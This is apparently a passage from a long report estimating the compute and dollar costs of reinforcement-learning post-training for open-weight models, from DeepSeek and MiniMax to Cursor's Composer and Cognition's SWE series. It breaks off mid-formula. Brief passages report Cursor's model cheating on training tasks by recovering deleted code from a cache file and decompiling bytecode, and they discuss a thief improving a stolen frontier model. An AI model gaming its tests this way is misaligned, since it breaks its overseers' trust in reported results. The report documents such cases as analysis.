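DeepSeek kept V3's size for its next models and increased the amount of RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists insufficient post-training compute among the main weaknesses of open models and states that DeepSeek's own post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on several reasoning benchmarks, so a model of V3's size and architecture, with one change to how it handles long texts, was still competitive a year later.

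DeepSeek gives the 10% without GPU-hours, so it is harder to interpret than the figures for R1. If "pretraining cost" means the 2.664 million H800-hours that V3 took, post-training used more than 266,000 hours, which would cost about $530,000. The 10% is only a lower limit, so the true share could be 11% or several times that. It also covers all post-training, while the figure for R1 covers the RL runs and data creation. Even so, the share had probably at least doubled since R1.

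V3.2 also needed continued pretraining, on about 946 billion tokens, to teach the model a form of attention that uses less compute. At V3's pretraining speed, this would take about 170,000 H800-hours, more than the total reported for R1. The new attention reduced the compute needed to generate long rollouts, so a developer planning a lot of RL on long tasks could save enough to make up for the extra pretraining, but one planning only a small run probably could not.

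| Model | Compute reported for post-training | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5,000 H800-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 H800-hours | 5.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | About 258,000 H800-hours, RL only | Not reported; about 15% of the estimated continued pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Not reported | More than 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Not reported | Not reported |

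*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two newly pretrained models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, three times as much as for V3, and about 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash.

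The chapters on pretraining and post-training give no GPU-hours or dollar costs, and no ratio between the two phases, so DeepSeek's reports don't show whether the share kept rising after V3.2. If it had stayed at 10%, V4-Pro's post-training would have cost about $1.6 million, assuming V3's efficiency and the same price per hour. That is three times the equivalent figure for V3.2. Costs can therefore rise for someone who already has the pretrained weights even when RL's share of the total does not.

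DeepSeek changed several things that affect the cost of RL. With a million tokens in context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache memory as V3.2. DeepSeek also generated rollouts with most of the weights stored at 4 bits per number. However, it built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, which adds a cost that GPU-hours don't include.

In late July 2026 DeepSeek released an official version of V4-Flash that kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, with more emphasis on coding and tool use, according to *DeepSeek 给大模型划出的「斩杀线」，斩的到底是什么* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the update an impressive fine-tune. This is close to what someone who already has a model's weights would want to do, though DeepSeek had the advantage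 of its own tasks, software and experience with the model.

### Many specialists, one released model

From V3.2 onwards, it also became harder to say which runs belong in the budget. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, software engineering and web search. Each started from the same base model and went through its own large-scale RL. The specialists then generated training examples for a single general model, which was only slightly weaker than each specialist in that specialist's field. Thousands of further RL steps on the general model closed the gap.

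V4 used more than ten specialists and a different way of merging them, called on-policy distillation, in place of the last stage of RL. The combined model writes its own rollouts. A specialist in the relevant field reads them and produces its own probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the combined model's probabilities towards these. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*, training minimises

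L(θ) = Σ w_i × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei)

where π_θ is the combined model, π_Ei is specialist *i*, and w_i is the weight that DeepSeek gives to that specialist. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The combined model gets feedback on every token, whereas RL with a simple success test gives it one score for the whole rollout. If one specialist reads each rollout, the arithmetic is about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token (2 to generate, 2 for the specialist to read and 6 to train), compared with 8 for ordinary RL. But this step only works once the specialists exist, and their RL costs extra.

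A budget that covered only the merging would therefore leave out much of the RL behind the model. If a developer trained ten specialists on a base model like V3, and each took as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, the specialists would use about a million GPU-hours, or 38% of V3's pretraining, before any merging. The developer could still report only a few per cent by counting just the run that produced the released weights. DeepSeek does not say whether its figure of more than 10% for V3.2 includes the specialists.

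R1-Zero's weights are not part of R1, but DeepSeek included R1-Zero's cost in R1's total because its outputs helped train R1. V3's budget, however, leaves out the cost of the R1-series model that V3 learned from. Either choice is reasonable, but the two budgets don't cover the same kinds of costs.

Anyone who has the combined weights gets the results of all the specialists' RL without paying for that training. Someone who wants to improve the model in only one field, such as web search, could train a single specialist and skip the merging, at perhaps a tenth of the cost of training a full set. The broad improvement that a general-purpose product needs would cost much more.

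### What a published budget can establish

DeepSeek's budgets for V3 and R1 are complete enough for outsiders to check. The number of chips, running time, chip-hours and price all agree, and the amount of pretraining is plausible for a model of that size. R1's low utilisation suggests that DeepSeek had no need to understate its hours, since the chips could in principle have done the same arithmetic in far less time. However, these checks would not reveal unreported runs, so outsiders can't tell from the table how many attempts came before the ones it lists.

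Developers also choose what to count, and they have reason to look efficient. The abstract of MiniMax's report includes the $534,700 figure but omits the continued pretraining that came before the RL. A ratio given without the two amounts behind it, such as DeepSeek's "exceeding 10%", is even harder to check.

The published figures are best read as evidence that a capable team reached a given result with roughly that much compute in its final runs. They do not show the minimum compute needed, and the next improvement might take much more. The companies that reported them were also behind the leaders. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was roughly three to six months behind the best closed models, so its budgets are weak evidence of how much compute RL takes at the frontier.

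## Open reasoning models trained by outsiders from public models

DeepSeek and MiniMax applied RL to models they had pretrained themselves. Other groups have applied it to weights that someone else pretrained and published, so their costs are a better guide to what RL would cost someone who holds a model's weights. Many of these groups started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

### Runs costing from $30 to a few thousand dollars

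*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, applied DeepSeek's R1-Zero method to small Qwen2.5 models, with a training script for two GPUs. Its main task was the Countdown game, in which a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The Independent reported a cost of under $30 in *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*. The headline overstated the result, because the Berkeley group had reproduced the training method on one puzzle and had not produced a model that could replace R1.

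By late 2026, a few hundred dollars paid for RL on much harder tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to fix problems in real software projects. Each run made 10,240 rollouts and took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours, or at most about $800 at $2 an hour. When they trained on an ordinary set of tasks, all eight attempts at a task got the same score 38% of the time, so the model learned nothing from those rollouts.

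Luo, Tan and colleagues built DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, for $4,500. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, and trained it further on about 40,000 competition problems. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, which are slower Nvidia chips than the H100. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%, a little above the 40.0% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The group saved compute by keeping rollouts short at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 tokens at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520.

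Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's procedure directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for a model this small. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours and has about 25 times as many active parameters. The estimate is high for the model's size partly because the A100 is slower than the H800, and probably also because the software was less efficient and DeepSeek had not yet published its full settings.

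### Runs on 32-billion-parameter models

DeepSeek also tried the R1-Zero method on a public model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reached 47% on AIME 2024. Other groups could start from the same model and compare their results directly with DeepSeek's.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the published recipe, plain GRPO, raised the model's score from near 0% to only 30%. Five changes to the training together raised it to 50%. One change, which added six points, was to stop learning from answers that had hit the length limit, since the reasoning in them might have been sound. The last, which added eight points, was to discard questions that the model always or never solved and sample more until the batch contained only questions with mixed results. ByteDance and Tsinghua released the code and 17,000 mathematics problems, so later groups could start with these improvements.

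In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached 48.1% from the same base with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. They emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but their steps were much larger. Each step used 64 attempts at each of 128 questions, or 8,192 rollouts, so the full run of 1,200 steps produced 9.8 million rollouts. If DeepSeek used 512 rollouts per step on Qwen2.5-32B, as it did for R1-Zero, ten times as many steps would have produced only 6.1 million.

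PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts how well an attempt will score. Here the critic was as large as the model, which raises the arithmetic from about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token to about 14. Assuming rollouts averaged 2,000 tokens, the run would have taken about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about 9,000 H100-hours at 30% of peak speed, and probably several times more in practice, because RL seldom keeps chips that busy. In the project's setup guide, *Open Reasoner Zero*, this run starts on 16 machines, while a version with 0.5 billion parameters fits on a single H800.

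The model was trained on mathematics and reasoning problems, but it also improved somewhat on other subjects. Hu and colleagues report that it scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test across many academic subjects, compared with 69.2% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B.

DeepSWE is a software engineering agent trained from Qwen3-32B with RL alone. According to Together AI, training used 4,500 tasks and 64 H100s over six days. That is about 9,200 H100-hours, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 an hour. The model's release page, *DeepSWE Preview*, reports a gain of about 20 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, and a score of 59.0% with one answer selected from 16 attempts at each task. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 42.2% for DeepSWE with a single attempt and 23.2% for Qwen3-32B, although the two models ran in different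 agent software.

### Two larger runs

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how the company removed parts of the network to reduce it to 253 billion parameters, trained it further to recover lost performance, fine-tuned it on written reasoning and then applied RL to mathematics and science questions. The RL took about 140,000 H100-hours, or about ten days on 576 chips, close to the 147,000 H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $280,000.

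Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's RL took around 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for pretraining. Nvidia had also shrunk the network so that it would need less compute to run. Repairing it afterward took more compute than the RL, about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP for 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of continued pretraining. Someone else with the weights could skip the shrinking and the repair. Even with the repair, the total is about 1% of Meta's pretraining compute.

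RL raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 66.4% to 76.0%, and its score on AIME 2025 from 60.4% to 72.5%. The final scores also reflect two short additional rounds of RL, for following instructions and for helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 70.0% on AIME 2025.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the start-up Prime Intellect built from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had pretrained. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. For RL, the company used 480 H200s, which are H100s with more memory. Each step processed 4,096 rollouts in about 25 minutes, using about 200 H200-hours, or $400 at $2 per H200-hour. A thousand such steps would cost about $400,000.

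Prime Intellect also gives a figure for the whole project, which few others do. It had a cluster of 512 H200s for two months and used it for supervised fine-tuning, RL and experiments. Full use of the cluster would be about 750,000 H200-hours, or $1.5 million. This is closer to the cost of R&D compute than to the cost of a final run, although it leaves out salaries and software development.

Z.ai had post-trained the same base model as INTELLECT-3, so the two versions can be compared. On AIME 2025, INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% and Z.ai's version scored 82.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 69.3% and 61.5%, but on GPQA the two were only about a point apart. Prime Intellect ran all the tests itself, using the same settings for both models. Z.ai's newer and larger GLM-4.6 scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on all three tests.

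| Model | Starting point | Compute or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Under $30 | Learned the Countdown game |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | 3,800 A100-hours | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B base | At least 9,000 H100-hours (rough estimate) | AIME 2024: near 0% to 48.1% |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | About 9,200 H100-hours | SWE-bench Verified: 23.2% to 42.2% |
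| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B, reduced to 253 billion parameters | 140,000 H100-hours, RL only | AIME 2025: 60.4% to 72.5% |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air base | Up to 750,000 H200-hours, all work | AIME 2025: 88.0% (Z.ai's version: 82.0%) |

### Copying another model's reasoning

Several of these models had learned to reason before their RL began, because their developers had fine-tuned them on a stronger model's reasoning traces (its written working). DeepSeek similarly used an intermediate model's solutions to make R1. This form of distillation takes much less compute than RL, partly because the developer doesn't have to generate rollouts with the model being trained.

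Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up open reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on 114,000 of R1's solutions, which took 2,880 H100-hours, or about $5,800. The method also works for software engineering. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter coding model on about 8,000 recorded attempts in 12 hours on 8 H800s, which costs less than $200, excluding the cost of generating the attempts. In the comparison in *SWE-Master* (2026), that model scores 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, not far below DeepSWE, whose RL used about a hundred times as many chip-hours.

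The number of examples needed is less clear. Nvidia notes that some projects, including s1 by Muennighoff and colleagues, suggest that a small set of examples is enough to bring out reasoning, especially in mathematics. In Nvidia's own programming experiments, performance kept improving as the number of examples rose from 25,000 to 736,000.

Training on another model's outputs can add more to a model's score than the RL that follows. Hu and colleagues applied RL directly to a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and reached only 3.5% on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR, which is the same size, started at 28.8% because DeepSeek had already trained its starting model on R1's outputs, and RL added 14 points. The two projects also differed in other ways, but the same pattern appears at 32 billion parameters. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 72.9% for the Qwen model of that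 size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Groups that applied RL directly to a base model reached 50% or less. Further RL raised the DeepSeek-trained model to 82.2%.

The compute used for RL alone understates what it took to produce these models. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and INTELLECT-3 were trained on traces generated by DeepSeek's reasoning models, and Phi-4-reasoning was trained on traces from o3-mini. Prime Intellect's first round of fine-tuning used about 217 billion tokens. If an R1 model generated all of them, that took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly as much as Prime Intellect used for one training pass over them. Neither figure includes the RL that trained R1 to reason. Epoch AI therefore warns that a reasoning model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much compute its training took.

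Nvidia found that fine-tuning on R1's traces brought its model close to R1's level, and only RL took it further. It also found that more of this fine-tuning could make the later RL less successful, so it started RL from an earlier version of the fine-tuned model than the best-scoring one. It used no RL for reasoning on its smaller models, because early tests suggested that distillation worked better for them.

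Dettmers (2026) describes a project at the non-profit Ai2, where five researchers began with 32 GPUs and later had 96. Their method fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on a private codebase in a couple of GPU-days, and the resulting agent rivals or exceeds its teacher on that codebase. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for a 32-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. Two other 2026 models of about the same size, trained with both imitation and RL, scored almost the same, at 61.4% in *SWE-Master* and 63.5% in *SWE-TRACE*. The effect of RL is clearer within a single project, such as *SWE-Master*, where it raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4%.

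Someone with a model's weights can use this method only if a stronger model is available to copy from. One is usually available for an older open-weight model. A thief who has just stolen the world's best model has no stronger model to copy from and would have to improve it mainly through RL, as its developer does.

### How far to trust the scores

AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The three attempts at RL on Qwen2.5-32B scored 47%, 48.1% and 50%, all within one question of each other. Averaging over many answers to each question, as these groups did, reduces the effect of luck in any one answer, but the test is still very small.

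Some of the test questions may also have been in the training data. Luo and colleagues checked their own training problems for overlap with the tests, but outsiders can't easily check what text the base model was pretrained on. The AIME 2024 questions were already public when Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Nvidia regards AIME 2025 as a safer test for this reason. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored 8 points lower on it than on AIME 2024, and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 12 points lower, though the 2025 questions may have been harder.

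Leaked answers probably don't explain the gains from RL. Llama-Nemotron Ultra improved by 12 points on the 2025 test and by 6 on the 2024 test, and the 32-billion-parameter Skywork model improved by 14 and 9 points respectively. If the models had mainly been recalling answers, the gains should have been larger on the older test.

It is harder to tell how much the models learned from correct rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that even random rewards raise the mathematics scores of some base models, so an improvement over the base doesn't prove that the rewards were correct. Comparing RL runs that start from the same base avoids this problem. In *DAPO*, the final version scored 20 points higher than plain GRPO because of changes to the training.

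Software engineering scores have a different weakness, because the tests used to check a model's code contain many errors. Zhang and colleagues had two advanced models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks from public software projects. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, at least one test rejected a reasonable fix. In a cleaned set, 26% of the different solutions that passed the tests were still wrong. Removing or repairing the faulty tasks raised the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points, with the same number of tasks and similar difficulty. Benchmarks have the same problem. In work that Zhang and colleagues cite, stricter tests rejected a fifth of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, so small differences between agents' scores on it are not very informative.

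### The entry price and the frontier

The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. DeepScaleR beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, but by the end of 2025 INTELLECT-3 had twice DeepScaleR's score on AIME 2024. In *SWE-TRACE*, an open model with 30 billion parameters scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026. That was above o3, which scored 58.4% in the same agent software, but well below Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2%. Stronger closed models have since replaced both. Small open models can therefore overtake a leading model from about a year earlier on this kind of task, partly because they can learn from the outputs of stronger models.

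A research group can spend $5,000 to $20,000 on compute and clearly improve an open-weight model in one field where answers can be scored automatically, using free software and published problems. A small company spent about $1.5 million and did better than the original developer on several tests, starting from the same base model. These figures exclude salaries and, in most cases, failed runs.

Llama-Nemotron Ultra came closest to leading the field. Its RL cost about $280,000, and in April 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it as the most intelligent open model. But Nvidia also paid for the other stages of training and used R1's reasoning as training data. Epoch AI considered the model comparable to o1, at a time when OpenAI already had the much stronger o3.

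These runs also used little compute because most of the outsiders trained on short mathematics problems. Lambert warns that estimates based on small runs like these will be too low for RL at the frontier, where tasks can last for hours.

They also did not reach the limit of what RL could add. Rewards for INTELLECT-3 were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped training, and Hu and colleagues saw no sign of saturation as they added training data. A larger budget would probably have improved the models further, but we can't tell by how much from a single run.

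No outsider has publicly run RL on the weights of a leading closed model. All of these groups started from models that others had surpassed, and many had a stronger model to learn from. Their results therefore don't show whether spending $20,000, or even $1.5 million, would noticeably improve a frontier model.

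## Large commercial runs that start from open weights

Companies with products to sell have used far more compute to train other developers' open-weight models than the research groups and start-ups described so far did. Two of them, Cursor and Cognition, have published enough to trace their work from one model to the next. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Cognition makes Devin, an agent that works through software projects.

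### Twenty times more RL on the same base

Cursor built its Composer 1.5 model from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled RL 20 times further, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, quotes Cursor's statement in the announcement that the compute for post-training "surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model".

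For Composer 1.5, the ratio f of added training compute to pretraining compute was therefore above 1, compared with about 0.055 for DeepSeek-R1. Having the pretrained weights would have saved less than half of the total compute behind Composer 1.5. Cursor gave no amounts, so f could have been 1.1 or considerably more. If post-training was nearly all RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, then Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as its pretraining, much like R1's.

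Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives higher scores for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1 on three benchmarks. Scores rose from 40.0% to 47.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 56.9% to 65.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual (which covers several programming languages), and from 38.0% to 44.2% on CursorBench (which Cursor made from its own engineers' coding sessions). Some of the improvement may have had other causes, because Composer 1.5 had also learned to write out its reasoning before acting and to summarise its progress when it ran out of room for text.

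### Composer 2 and a stronger base

For Composer 2, which came out in March 2026, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor had compared candidate models on how well they knew programming, tracked a changing state and predicted Cursor's private code, and on how efficiently they would run.

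Without any training by Cursor, the new open-weights model K2.5 scored 47.3% on Terminal-Bench and 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual when run in Cursor's software. Both scores on these public tests are within a point of those of Composer 1.5, which Cursor built by scaling up RL twentyfold on an older base. K2.5 was still well behind Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, at 36.0%.

Cursor trained K2.5 in two phases, starting with continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of the compute went to sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended these to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning followed. In an earlier test on a smaller model, Cursor found that better prediction of code led to higher rewards in RL.

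In the RL phase, the model worked on programming tasks in a copy of the Cursor product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Rewards depended on whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor also penalised long attempts. The penalty rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly but still spend longer on hard ones.

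Because of these extra rewards, Cursor had to change the GRPO formula that DeepSeek had used, which divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed and one loses 0.02 for untidy style, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about −3.9, which penalizes it more strongly than a wrong answer usually would be. Cursor dropped the division, so the advantage in this example is about −0.02.

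Cursor also looked at whether RL taught the model anything new. Some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model more likely to pick solutions it could already find, so the base model sets a ceiling on later training. If so, the average score should rise during training while the best score out of several attempts stays flat. In Cursor's run, both rose steadily. This is evidence against a low ceiling, at least for a model of this quality on these tasks, though it comes from one run and tests that Cursor chose.

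### How much of the compute was Cursor's own

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer found the model's name within hours by intercepting the editor's traffic. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement.

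Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). He was answering criticism that Cursor had hidden how much it relied on Moonshot, so he had a reason to stress the company's own contribution.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint and says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* repeats this as Cursor's claim and adds no separate evidence.

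If the base accounted for a share *b* of the total compute, Cursor's own training used (1 − b)/b times as much compute as the base's pretraining. That is 3 times for Composer 2 and about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5.

Moonshot developed K2.5 from an earlier model, Kimi K2, which it pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K2 also had 32 billion active parameters, the usual rule gives

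6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is slightly less than the figure for DeepSeek-V3. It would cost about $4.8 million at V3's efficiency, or about $6 million at 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour and $2 an hour. Multiplying by Cursor's ratios gives the following estimates, which are only as good as the shares behind them:

| Model | Base's share of compute | Cursor's training relative to pretraining | Cursor's FLOP (estimate) | Cursor's cost (estimate) |
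|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Less than half | More than 1 | – | – |
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 3 | 9 × 10^24 | $14–18 million |
| Composer 2.5 | About 15% | About 5.7 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $27–34 million |

The estimate for Composer 2 is around fifty times the figure DeepSeek reported for R1 and about ten times the most Prime Intellect could have spent on chips for all of INTELLECT-3.

These estimates could be too low, because Moonshot pretrained K2.5 further after K2. If that second round was as large as the first, all the figures double. It is also unclear whether Cursor measured compute in FLOP or chip time. For R1-Zero, the ratio of RL to pretraining was about twenty times higher in GPU-hours than in FLOP. If Cursor counted FLOP, the dollar costs are probably too low, because RL keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. If it counted chip time, the dollar costs are about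 right and the FLOP estimates are too high.

It is also unclear whether Cursor counted failed runs and experiments, or whether Composer 2.5's 85% includes compute Cursor had already used for Composer 2.

Both shares include continued pretraining as well as RL. Continued pretraining probably used several times as much compute as RL for MiniMax-M1, but that is unlikely for Composer 2. To take up half of Cursor's compute on Composer 2, continued pretraining would have needed about 23 trillion tokens, more than Moonshot used to pretrain K2. RL therefore probably took most of the compute, and by itself probably used more than the base model's pretraining.

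### What Cursor changed for Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 used almost twice as much added compute as Composer 2. Scores rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench.

During RL, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. Cursor's automated monitoring also caught the model cheating. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface.

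Cursor also tried to get more information out of each rollout. Its rollouts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end barely reflects one bad tool call among hundreds. For a message that could have been better, Cursor inserted a short hint just before it, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changed the model's next-token probabilities, and Cursor then trained the model to match them without the hint, for that message only. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint added. It needs no stronger model, so a company that already has a leading model could use it too.

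*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports an outside test of Composer 2.5, a specialist model trained from open weights. The model scored 63 on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, close to the best general models available at the time, Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. Running Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task, about a tenth of the $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

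### Why the largest gain was on Cursor's own test

The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and two rivals from the same period. All the scores come from *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Where there is a second figure, it is the developer's own or, for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
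| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 (65.4) | 75.8 (77.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |

Cursor's training added 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrinks to 0.7 points when measured against the score Moonshot reported for K2.5.

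Much of this difference probably comes from the software around the model. K2.5 scored 8 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual and 3.5 points lower on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's software than in Moonshot's. Cursor trained the model on its own tools, so part of the gain came from the model adapting to them. This effect is largest on CursorBench, because its tasks come from sessions in the same product.

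The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its description is only 390 characters long. A public model may have had little practice making long changes from short, vague instructions, which would leave it more room to improve. Cursor argues that public benchmarks leak into training data and narrow the differences between models. If so, a base model that already does well on SWE-bench would have little left to gain there.

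The CursorBench result is weaker evidence of general ability for two further reasons. First, Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor used CursorBench throughout training and evaluation. Choosing methods and checkpoints by their score on a test tends to raise that score even if the model never trains on the test. Second, private tests can leak into training data. When Cursor released a later model, Grok 4.5, it left CursorBench out of the comparison because an old copy of its codebase had got into the training data, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

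The 14-point gain on Terminal-Bench is probably the best single estimate of what the training added. Cursor did not write that test, and Moonshot's own score for K2.5 was only slightly higher than the baseline, at 50.8%, which still leaves a gain of at least 11 points.

### Training a model that already had extensive RL

K2.5 had plenty of room to improve at software engineering. Cognition's work is a harder test because the starting model's developer had already trained it heavily for such tasks.

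Cognition's first RL project used 32 H200s and a few interns to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU code, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarises a talk by the company's research lead. Later models in its SWE series handled whole software tasks. Cognition trained one of them, SWE-1.6, on thousands of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to its *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. A thousand of these chips running for a week would exceed the 147,000 H800-hours used for R1, and each is much faster than an H800.

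Many of the runs failed. Training would go well for perhaps 200 steps and then collapse. The researchers would find the cause, change the algorithm and start again. The new run would follow nearly the same path to the point where the old one collapsed and then continue past it, so each restart repeated work the company had already paid for.

Another obstacle was that RL makes a model more certain of its choices. Once its attempts at a task all look alike, it can learn little from comparing them, and progress stops. For SWE-1.7, Cognition adjusted its method to make this loss of variety very slow, so that it could train for longer. SWE-1.7 started from Kimi K2.7, according to a Cognition post reproduced by TraeAI. A model trained from existing weights also inherits the original model's behaviour. Cognition wrote that K2.7 had completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights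 concerns, and that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness in response.

For its next model, SWE-2, Cognition started from Kimi K3. Moonshot had published K3's weights in late July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active, according to Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*. Moonshot had already used RL on long tasks with tools, in 51 million sandboxes, as codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes. Cognition released SWE-2 on 10 September. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives these scores:

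| Test | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

Cognition's RL added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each of the four tests. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark and has only 100 tasks in this version, so 5.8 points there amounts to about six tasks. But the other scores rose by similar amounts, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 4 was as large as on FrontierCode, so the improvement probably did not come from luck or from a test that suited the company.

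Some of the training went towards making the model cheaper to run. Cognition scored each rollout with

R = S − λ_e × C

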